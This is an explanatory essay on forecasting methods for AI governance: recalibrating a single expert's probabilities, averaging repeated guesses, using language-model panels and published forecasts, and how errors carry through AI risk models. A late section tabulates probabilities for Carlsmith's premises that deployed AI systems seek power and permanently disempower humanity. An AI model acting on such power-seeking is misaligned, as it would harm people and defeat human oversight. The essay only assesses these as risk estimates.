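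Pooling the experts' whole distributions and taking the median gave an average error of 3.8 with equal weights and 2.2 with performance weights. Both are lower than the 6.3 for the best single expert, but they come from a different set of 49 panels. With errors this uneven, a few questions could account for the difference. Cooke also used the same questions to choose the best expert and to measure the errors.

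An analyst could test several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. That score will partly reflect luck, so the chosen expert should answer a second set of seed questions before anyone relies on the score. Even the best candidate may be poorly calibrated. In a study of five experts that Cooke lists as "Spain", the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of only 0.00004. An analyst who can persuade five people to answer seed questions can often persuade them to answer the target questions too, and would then have a panel instead of a single expert.

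### Correcting an expert's ranges

Instead of rejecting an overconfident expert, an analyst can recalibrate the answers, which means adjusting them by a rule fitted to the expert's record. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, developed such a rule for percentiles, building on work by Morris and others. It uses three multipliers:

corrected median = β × median

corrected 5th percentile = corrected median − α_L × (median − 5th percentile)

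corrected 95th percentile = corrected median + α_U × (95th percentile − median)

An expert with perfect percentiles needs multipliers of 1. If β is below 1, the expert's medians are too high. If α_L or α_U is above 1, the expert has put that limit too close to the median.

If the expert's medians are about right but both limits should be 1.5 times as far from the median, the earlier answer of 35, 80 and 180 staff becomes 12.5, 80 and 230. With a multiplier of 2, the lower limit would be −10 staff, so the analyst would have to cut the distribution off at zero or stretch it on a logarithmic scale.

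Clemen and Lichtendahl tried the method on one expert from a study of space debris. The expert had given percentiles for the number of radar-tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. Two or three of the true numbers should have been outside the 90 per cent ranges, but 18 were. The fitted multipliers had medians of 0.41 for β, 2.07 for α_L and 7.73 for α_U, which means that the expert's medians were about two and a half times too high and the upper limits should have been nearly eight times as far from the median.

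For the following year, the expert gave 572, 712 and 865 objects. The correction changed this to 2, 335 and 1,490, a range five times as wide. The corrected range reflects the uncertainty better, but the expert adds little to it. The true numbers for the previous 26 years were all between 12 and 823, so an analyst could have got a narrower range from the records alone. The 26 seeds were also consecutive years of one series. The model treats them as separate evidence about the expert's habits, although one misunderstanding of how much launches vary could have caused most of the misses.

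Even with independent seed questions, the right correction is hard to estimate. Suppose 12 of 20 true answers fall inside an expert's 90 per cent ranges. The share that would do so in the long run could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If the medians are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges need to be between 1.3 and 3.5 times as wide to contain 90 per cent of true answers.

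Clemen and Lichtendahl therefore built a second model that also uses other experts' records. It assumes that each expert's multipliers come from a common distribution, which the model estimates from all seven experts in the debris study. For the expert above, the probability that α_L was below 1.5 fell from 32 per cent in the first model to almost zero in the second. The corrected forecast hardly changed, at 0, 374 and 1,418.

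The second model can correct estimates from an expert who has answered no seed questions. If a new expert from the same field gave 400, 450 and 500 objects, the model would change these to 38, 417 and 1,202, only because the other seven experts were so overconfident. An analyst with one AI policy expert has no such records from other experts in the field and would have to use records from another field.

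### Correcting the probability of an event

For events, analysts usually work with log-odds. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe the standard rule, which changes a stated probability *p* into a corrected one *p*′:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

The slope *a* is below 1 if the expert's probabilities are too extreme and above 1 if they are too cautious. In the simplest version, *b* is zero. If the slope is 0.6 and the expert says 90 per cent, the expert's log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, which converts back to a probability of about 79 per cent.

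With *b* at zero, a slope below 1 moves every answer towards 50 per cent, which is a problem for rare events. The expert's 30 per cent for the federal audit law would rise to 38 per cent, although most bills fail. The analyst can choose *b* so that answers move towards a base rate instead. For a base rate of 10 per cent, *b* is (1 − 0.6) × ln(0.1/0.9) = −0.88.

| Stated probability | 5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
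|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected towards 50% | 15% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| Corrected towards 10% | 7% | 20% | 29% | 41% | 61% |

The same slope therefore raises the probability of an audit law in one version and lowers it in the other. An analyst can check which version fits by looking at the seed questions the expert answered with about 30 per cent. If fewer than 30 per cent of those events happened, raising such answers would make them worse.

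The slope itself is very uncertain after 20 seeds. Suppose the expert gives ten events a 90 per cent chance, of which eight happen, and ten others a 70 per cent chance, of which six happen. With *b* at zero, the slope that fits these results best is 0.60. Its standard error is approximately

1 / √(Σ x² *p*′(1 − *p*′)) = 0.32

where x is the log-odds that the expert stated for each event. A 95 per cent interval for the slope therefore runs from about 0 to 1.2. If the slope is 0, the expert's "90 per cent" means 50 per cent, and if it is 1.2, it means 93. A slope of 1 is well inside the interval, so the expert may not need correcting at all. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 200 events.

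A Bayesian prior makes the estimate steadier. Suppose that among comparable experts, slopes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The analyst averages the two estimates, weighting each by one over its squared error:

(0.8/0.2² + 0.6/0.32²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.32²) = 0.74

The standard error falls to 0.17. The expert's 90 per cent now becomes 84 per cent, with a plausible range from 71 to 91.

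But the prior influences this result more than the expert's own 20 answers do, so the choice of comparable experts matters. When Tetlock's political experts were 90 per cent confident, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a slope of 0.39. If the analyst used a prior centred on 0.4 instead of 0.8, the expert's 90 per cent would become 73 per cent. Nobody has published slopes for specialists in AI policy, so an analyst should show the result under at least two priors.

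### Does recalibration help on new questions?

A correction always looks good on the answers used to fit it, so testing it on later answers is fairer. Han and Budescu did this with 99 people's forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, covering 2001 to 2017. The forecasters spread their probability over ranges of possible values for inflation, economic growth and unemployment. Once the outcome of an earlier round was known, Han and Budescu fitted a slope to the group's average forecast from that round and used that slope to correct individual forecasts in a later round.

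The table shows the average scores before and after correction. The measure is a version of the Brier score for ordered ranges, and lower is better.

| Period forecast | Inflation | Economic growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
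| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For current-year forecasts, the correction reduced all three scores by about a third and improved 79 per cent of individual forecasts. For longer-range forecasts, it made almost every average score worse. One likely reason is that the analyst has to wait for outcomes before fitting a slope, so a correction for forecasts two years ahead comes from forecasts made at least two years earlier, when the economy may have been different. The audit question resolves in about 13 months, and its outcome will depend on a Congress that has not yet met, so an old slope may not fit it either.

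The test also doesn't show that an analyst can learn one person's slope. The survey's membership kept changing, so Han and Budescu had to use slopes for the whole group. They cite a study by Turner and others of forecasters in the US intelligence tournament, in which correcting each person's probabilities before combining them worked best. Letting the correction differ between people improved the results only slightly. This gives an analyst who has 20 seed questions from one expert a reason to rely mostly on other people's records, provided those people are similar to the expert.

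However, a slope fitted to a crowd's forecasts may be wrong for a single expert. Averaging tends to make forecasts too cautious, and when Mellers and others corrected averaged forecasts in the same tournament, the best slope was usually above 1. Applying such a slope to an overconfident specialist's forecasts would make the errors larger.

### Objections to correcting an expert

The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1971 that correcting experts changes how they answer. If experts suspect that an analyst is adjusting their answers, he warned, both may end up "on the escalator to perdition". An expert who wants the report to say 90 per cent, and knows that the analyst uses a slope of 0.6, can say 97.5 per cent. If the expert exaggerates this way on every question, the next slope the analyst fits will be 0.36, and the expert will have to say 99.8 per cent to get the same result.

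Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument. They believe that most experts would rather be well calibrated and that someone could design a suitable system. Publishing the expert's original number next to the corrected one would be a partial remedy, because an exaggerated answer would then appear under the expert's name.

Cooke is less worried about experts gaming the scores. In *Building on Foundations*, he says that gaming is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that in all his applications he suspected only one expert of letting business interests affect the answers. With a single expert, though, an analyst has no other experts' answers to compare against.

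Another objection is that recalibration needs too much data. Clemen and Lichtendahl attribute this objection to Lichtenstein and others and to von Winterfeldt and Edwards, and reply that recalibration worked in their own example with 26 seed questions. But the expert in that example was so overconfident that even a rough correction was likely to help. For milder miscalibration, the calculation above suggests that 20 or 30 seed questions are too few without a prior.

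Cooke's method weights experts but leaves their distributions unchanged. He says in the interview that Bayesian approaches to combining experts "never achieved lift-off", and he asks anyone proposing an alternative method to validate it against observations. The lack of validation is a fair criticism of Clemen and Lichtendahl's paper, which shows how the correction works but doesn't test it on new questions. The criticism applies less to recalibration in general, because an analyst can fit a correction to half the seeds and test it on the rest, as Han and Budescu did with earlier and later surveys.

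Recalibration also requires a stronger assumption about the seeds than weighting does. Cooke asks critics who doubt that seeds are a guide to the target questions whether they would give equal weight on those questions to two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other massively overconfident. The argument is persuasive for a panel, because the expert who does better on the seeds only has to be likely to do better on the targets. An analyst correcting one expert also needs the error to be about the same size on the targets as on the seeds. Someone who is overconfident about state bills may be overconfident about federal ones, but not necessarily by the same amount.

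An analyst can avoid some of these problems by showing experts their results and letting them adjust their own answers, so that the final number is still the expert's. But Cooke points out that the calibration score assumes experts don't learn from the outcomes as they go, and says an analyst wants experts "who do not need to learn" from the elicitation. Once an expert has changed their habits in response to the results, the old score no longer describes them. The analyst needs new seed questions to find out whether the expert has improved, become too cautious or stayed the same.

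### Telling readers how far to trust the expert

Even if the analyst neither rejects nor corrects the expert, readers can use the record. Counts are clearer than a calibration score alone, because the score's meaning depends on the number of seeds. For the expert above, the analyst could write, "Of ten events given a 90 per cent chance, eight happened. Of ten given a 70 per cent chance, six happened." Readers can then see that the expert may be overconfident, but that 20 events are too few to be sure.

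Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions and saying whether each seed came from the same field as the target and whether it was a prediction or a retrodiction. This matters more with only one expert. Critics of the Classical Model, whom Calleo cites, have pointed out that experts' weights are sensitive to the choice of seeds. Whether a lone expert passes or fails depends just as much on that choice, and there are no other experts' results on the same seeds to show whether the questions were unusually easy or hard. The analyst can partly make up for this by scoring a simple rule, such as always giving the base rate, on the same questions.

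For the audit law, the published entry might then give the expert's original 30 per cent, the corrected probability under each prior, and the expert's record on 20 state bills. If the corrected probabilities range from 20 to 38 per cent, the entry should report that range, because an average of 29 would hide how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

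## Can one person make up for the missing panel?

A panel's main advantage is that its members make different mistakes. If one expert puts the chance of a federal audit law too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel in the average. This is why taking the median helped so much in the persuasion tournament. An expert working alone can try to get the same benefit by making several estimates at different times, having language models play the other panellists, or looking up other people's forecasts.

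How much any of this helps depends on how alike the errors are. Suppose *m* estimates have errors with the same variance, σ², and any two of the errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum is *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ², and dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to a tenth. If everyone makes the same error, *r* is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all. The correlation between experts in Cooke's panels was about 0.4. Two guesses by one person are more alike, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.8 for those.

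| Estimates averaged | Correlation of errors | Error variance, compared with one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two guesses by one person | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| A very large number of guesses by one person | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Two experts | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Ten experts | 0.4 | 0.46 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by about 5 per cent with a second guess from the same person and 32 per cent with ten experts. Adding one colleague's guess reduces the error more than adding any number of further guesses by the same person.

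### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they asked people to answer each question again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave roughly a third.

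These results fit the formula well. A second estimate reduces the variance by a fraction (1 − *r*)/2, which is 0.30 for another expert at a correlation of 0.4. A third of that reduction is 0.10, which is what the formula gives for one person answering twice at a correlation of 0.8. A tenth of it is 0.03, which implies a correlation of 0.94, so people who answer again immediately mostly repeat their first error.

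Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more independent second guess without a wait between guesses. About a hundred students estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Before answering again, half of them had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was more likely too high or too low. Averaging their two estimates reduced the error by about 4 per cent. For students who simply guessed again, the reduction was close to zero. Averaging a student's estimate with another student's reduced the error by about 7 per cent.

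The largest test used three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain, in which visitors could win money by guessing how many small objects were in a large transparent container. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million of these guesses in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

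All three studies tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities. Some of Vul and Pashler's answers were percentages, but a percentage of airports is a fact about the world in a way that the chance of Congress passing a law is not. The evidence on probabilities is thinner and less encouraging. In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely and colleagues (2000) found that averaging across people helped much more than averaging one person's repeated judgements.

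Arithmetic does guarantee a small gain of one kind. If the expert first gives the audit law 30 per cent and later 20, the Brier score of the average, 25 per cent, will be lower than the mean of the two separate scores by the square of half the gap:

((0.30 − 0.20) / 2)² = 0.0025

This holds whether or not the law passes, and it is also why averaging two close answers helps little. The average may still be no better than the first answer, because the second may be worse.

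New information can arrive between the two estimates when the question is a forecast rather than a historical date. If a committee votes on the bill during the three-week wait, the second estimate will differ from the first because the expert knows more, and averaging would give half the weight to an outdated number. The expert should average only if nothing important has changed, and otherwise use the later estimate. Herzog and Hertwig's instruction avoids this problem because the expert can follow it on the same afternoon with the same dossier.

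### Panels made of language models

A language model can supply a second opinion in seconds. Several research groups have simulated whole panels by prompting a model to answer as one specialist after another.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had copies of a language model play five invented specialists, or personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The personas explain their estimates and revise them as in a human Delphi study, and another copy of the model summarises the answers between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on the known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the other results in a single round.

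Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true success rates by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A baseline that guessed the mean of the other agents missed by 12 to 20 points. The personas were much worse at judging their own uncertainty, and the ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals, so a lone expert shouldn't report them as such.

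They also repeated three studies that human experts had already done. In one, two human panels estimated the chance of someone successfully developing malware with help from AI systems of varying skill. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. In another study, on sea level rise from melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

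In the third study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate the numbers in one of them, a ransomware scenario. The specialists gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Murray and colleagues also ran simulated experts, whose probabilities closely followed the humans' but whose estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often significantly lower. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. Their estimates gave a lower total risk, and nobody knows whether theirs or the specialists' were closer to the truth.

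Only one of the three projects tested its panel on real events whose outcomes were known. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, wanted probabilities for the claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. One such claim is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if it proves unsafe. This is a governance factor because it depends on whether executives would accept the cost.

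Barrett and colleagues created 50 simulated experts from GPT-4o-mini, a small model with training data up to October 2023. They asked these experts 100 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had posted after 1 December 2023 and had since resolved. The simulated experts answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their answers converged. Their combined probabilities were better calibrated than the Metaculus community's last forecasts, even though the community sometimes had over six months' more news.

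Calibration is only half of what a forecaster needs. Ruth, who says 50 per cent every time, can be perfectly calibrated, and the simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus did. The way Barrett and colleagues combined the answers is also questionable, because they gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds, which favours stubborn experts as much as knowledgeable ones. Many of the largest disagreements with Metaculus were on complex political and organisational questions, where an analyst of AI governance would most want help.

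### How well do the best models forecast?

Forecasting systems have improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI points out, this means a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

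By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. But the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

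Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. It argues that AI systems anchor their forecasts to market prices, so the forecasts move with the market even when it overreacts to news. It also reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small.

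Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Ten Pros, forecasters with excellent records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, during the same period, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. Metaculus then scores the median of the Pros' answers against the median of the ten best bots' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

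| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Pros still took the top four places when everyone competed individually. Other contests look similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

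A single expert can therefore get a machine forecast about as good as a top human forecaster's, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. Few experts in AI policy have a record that good. But an ordinary chatbot may not forecast that well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. In spring 2026, when Metaculus gave 65 bots the same simple prompt and a summary of the news, none reached the top ten.

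That prompt is still worth copying. It has the model consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way, and it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. An interviewer would take a human expert through much the same steps.

AI governance involves conditional questions, such as whether developers would publish audit reports if Congress passed the law. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. Researchers at the institute told him they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on them.

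The other gap is in forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He gives the example that in summer 2026 they put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year at 5 per cent. If Congress's willingness to act depends on what AI can do by 2027, human and AI forecasters may both get the probability of action wrong because they underestimate AI progress.

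### Fifty copies of one opinion

Unlike the members of a real panel, simulated experts share a model and its training data. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much their answers differed on the ransomware questions. In the first round, different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on two different models was 4.8 points apart. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

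These figures allow a rough calculation. If each estimate has error variance σ² and the errors of two estimates have correlation *r*, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*). The gap between two personas on one model is half the gap between two models, so 1 − *r* is a quarter as large. If *r* is 0.8 for two models, it is about 0.95 for two personas. Averaging five personas then leaves 96 per cent of a single estimate's error variance and averaging fifty leaves 95 per cent, while averaging two models leaves 90 per cent. With these correlations, an analyst reduces error more by adding a second company's model than by going from five personas to fifty.

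One mistake in the ransomware study shows how this happens. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid by victims who do pay. On each model, four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. These personas misread the question in the same way despite their different invented careers. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the personas' reasons and fixed most of the discrepancy by rewording the question. A simulated panel is useful for this even if nobody uses its numbers, because it can help a lone expert find unclear wording before committing to a forecast.

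Adding more systems doesn't always help either. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots did better, at about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

The same applies to averaging a model's forecast with an expert's. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and the model's error variance is twice the expert's. The variance of the simple average is

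(1 + 2 + 2 × 0.4 × √2) / 4 = 1.03

times the expert's own, so the expert would do slightly better without the model. Before averaging, the analyst should score both on the same seed questions.

### Has the model seen the answers?

Seed questions are harder to use with models than with people. A specialist may remember some of the answers, but a model with recent training data or web access will almost certainly have nearly all of them.

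Lorenz and Fritz's results illustrate the difficulty. When they hid the names of the AI agents and the tasks, the correlation between estimated and true success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets of tasks. The agents' names accounted for most of the difference. The model may have been using general information about which agents are more capable, which is legitimate evidence, or it may have memorized their published scores. Memorization is unlikely for two of the three sets, which came out after both models' training data ended. But an early version of the third was already public by then, as was the sea-level study.

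The safest test is to have the model and the expert answer questions that are still open on the same day, so that both are tested under the same conditions. An analyst could ask both in January to forecast what will happen to twenty state AI bills, then score the forecasts when the legislatures adjourn, though this takes months.

### Agreement and anchoring

Close agreement with human experts is reassuring only if the experts are right. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one human panel on malware but was much further from the other, and at most one of the human panels can be close to the truth. Models also learn from the reports and papers that experts write and read. If a model agrees with an expert because both rely on the same sources, its answer adds little information.

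Agreement means even less if the expert saw the model's number first. O'Hagan's course participants shifted their estimates after reading an arbitrary figure about the census, and a forecast with several paragraphs of plausible reasons could easily have a stronger effect.

Suppose an expert would have given the audit law 30 per cent, but first sees a model's forecast of 10. The expert moves halfway towards it and answers 20. If the analyst then averages the two forecasts, the result is 15 per cent, whereas averaging the original forecasts would have given 20. The model's forecast now has three-quarters of the weight instead of half, and the expert and the model appear to differ by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

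The remedy is for the expert to write down a first estimate, with reasons, before consulting any model. The expert can then read the model's reasons, check any new facts, and give a second estimate, as in the IDEA protocol. The expert should keep both estimates, because scoring them separately will show over time whether consulting the model improves their accuracy.

### Forecasts that other people have published

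Prediction markets and forecasting sites offer another free check, mostly from people the expert doesn't know. They can be very accurate on popular questions. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares Good Judgment's superforecasters with Polymarket, a market where people bet real money, using forecasts for 16 US Senate races from the day before the November 2026 election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086, better than the market's 0.101. Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasts, and one race was still undecided, but a lone analyst could have used either source to catch a serious mistake.

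Published forecasts are biased too. The study of about a million questions and contracts found them accurate on average, but *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that their probabilities are too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. An AI law doesn't fit exactly into any of these groups, so the analyst can't simply apply a correction. Obscure questions may also attract only a dozen forecasters.

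Often there is no forecast for the exact question, but a forecast for a broader event can still set an upper limit. Suppose a market gives a 15 per cent chance that Congress will pass any law regulating frontier developers by the end of 2027. A law requiring independent audits of those developers would count, so if the market is right, the chance of an audit law is at most 15 per cent. An expert who says 30 per cent disagrees with the market and should be able to explain why. It would be a good reason if a committee aide had told the expert that the leadership has agreed to a vote, because traders may not know this. The popularity of audits would be a poor reason, since traders can read the same polls.

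The expert should look at these forecasts only after recording a personal estimate and any estimates from models. The source of each number also matters. A model that searches the web may have found the market price and stayed close to it, and the expert may have seen the same price in a newsletter. Three forecasts of 15 per cent could then all rest on the opinion of a few traders.

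## What happens when one person's numbers enter an AI risk assessment?

A probability for the federal audit law can be useful by itself, but a risk assessment usually combines it with other numbers. An analyst might multiply it by the chance that regulators enforce the law, or list it beside the probabilities of twenty other risks. An error in one estimate then carries into the combined result, and its readers may never see the original estimate.

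### A panel of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm.

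The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. One of the risks, "competitive dynamics", is close to a governance factor because it involves developers or states racing to deploy unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and about 7 per cent with mitigations. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent.

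According to a footnote in the study, these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The methods section describes no seed questions, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. Yet they argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That argument depends on the 10 per cent being roughly right, which nobody has tested.

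The questions would also be hard to score. The experts received only a brief description of the mitigations, so they may have imagined different policies. The scale has no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts.

Saeri and colleagues report disagreement partly through 95 per cent confidence intervals, which they calculated by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the panel's answers and seeing how much the average changes. For "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to design weapons, the average was 21.5 per cent and the interval ran from 16.9 to 26.4. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts were much further apart. Its width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation among them was between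 about 14 points (2.4 × √34) and 31 points (2.4 × √163). An analyst who had asked only one of these experts could easily have got an answer of 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

### A small panel and a chain of events

The ransomware estimates in the previous section came from a method that SaferAI, a research organisation, developed for modelling AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Analysts choose a scenario and split it into the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage each successful attack causes. If 20 groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, 10 per cent succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.1 × $2 million = $20 million a year.

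The analysts further split the probability of success into probabilities for the steps of an attack. They first estimate every number for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how most of these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem, and repeat this for about five problems of increasing difficulty. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

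The experts follow the IDEA protocol and answer in the four-step format. They also do "simple calibration exercises", but Murray and colleagues describe these as preparation and report no scores. All experts have equal weight in the result.

Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he read the numbers critically, but noticing a planted error is easier than giving a calibrated probability. A lone expert could use the same test by having a colleague alter a few numbers in a draft before it goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer accepts the altered numbers, their approval of the others is little evidence that those are sound.

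The method preserves disagreement between experts by using one expert's answers for the whole chain each time it calculates the risk. A computer does this thousands of times, drawing random values from the chosen expert's distributions. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 90 per cent chance of success and another gives each step 70 per cent. The chain's chance of success is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) using the first expert's answers and 17 per cent (0.7⁵) using the second's, and the final distribution includes both. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each step, more than half of the draws would give 28 or 36 per cent, and much of the disagreement would be lost.

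With a single expert, every draw uses the same person's answers. The resulting range reflects the expert's stated uncertainty, but not the possibility that someone else would have answered differently throughout.

### One author and six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one person's estimate of the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. Carlsmith split this into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report for Good Judgment in 2023, and the table shows their median answers next to his.

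| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that can plan strategically become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
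| This leaves nearly all humans permanently without power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median probability for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for its parts. Each median in the table can come from a different person, so the product may not match anyone's view.

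Carlsmith's report uses no seed questions, and he says his premises are too imprecise to forecast in the way a prediction market would require. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which probabilities had changed. He also calls his original estimate "highly-unstable".

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, made up for the lack of a panel by publishing a dozen reviews of his report with the reviewers' own probabilities. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought this number was much too low.

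Carlsmith published a probability for each premise, so readers can see where he and the superforecasters disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than he did. The largest relative gap is on the fifth premise, that the damage would grow until humans permanently lost power. He gave it 40 per cent and they gave it 5. Using their figure for that premise alone would cut his total from 5 to 0.6 per cent. They also differ on the last premise, but that is partly an ethical question, and forecasting skill may not help much with it.

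### How an error grows along a chain

A governance forecast can have the same structure. Suppose Congress passes the audit law, and an analyst wants the probability that, by the end of 2030, a developer has fixed a serious flaw that one of the required audits found. Five things have to happen:

1. The responsible agency issues rules for the audits in time.
2. At least one independent firm qualifies as an auditor.
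3. A developer gives the firm the access it needs.
4. The audit finds a serious flaw.
5. The developer fixes it.

The expert gives each of the five events an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

| Correct probabilities | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 80% for every event | 33% |
| 90% for two events, 70% for two, 80% for one | 32% |
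| 70% for every event | 17% |
| 90% for every event | 59% |

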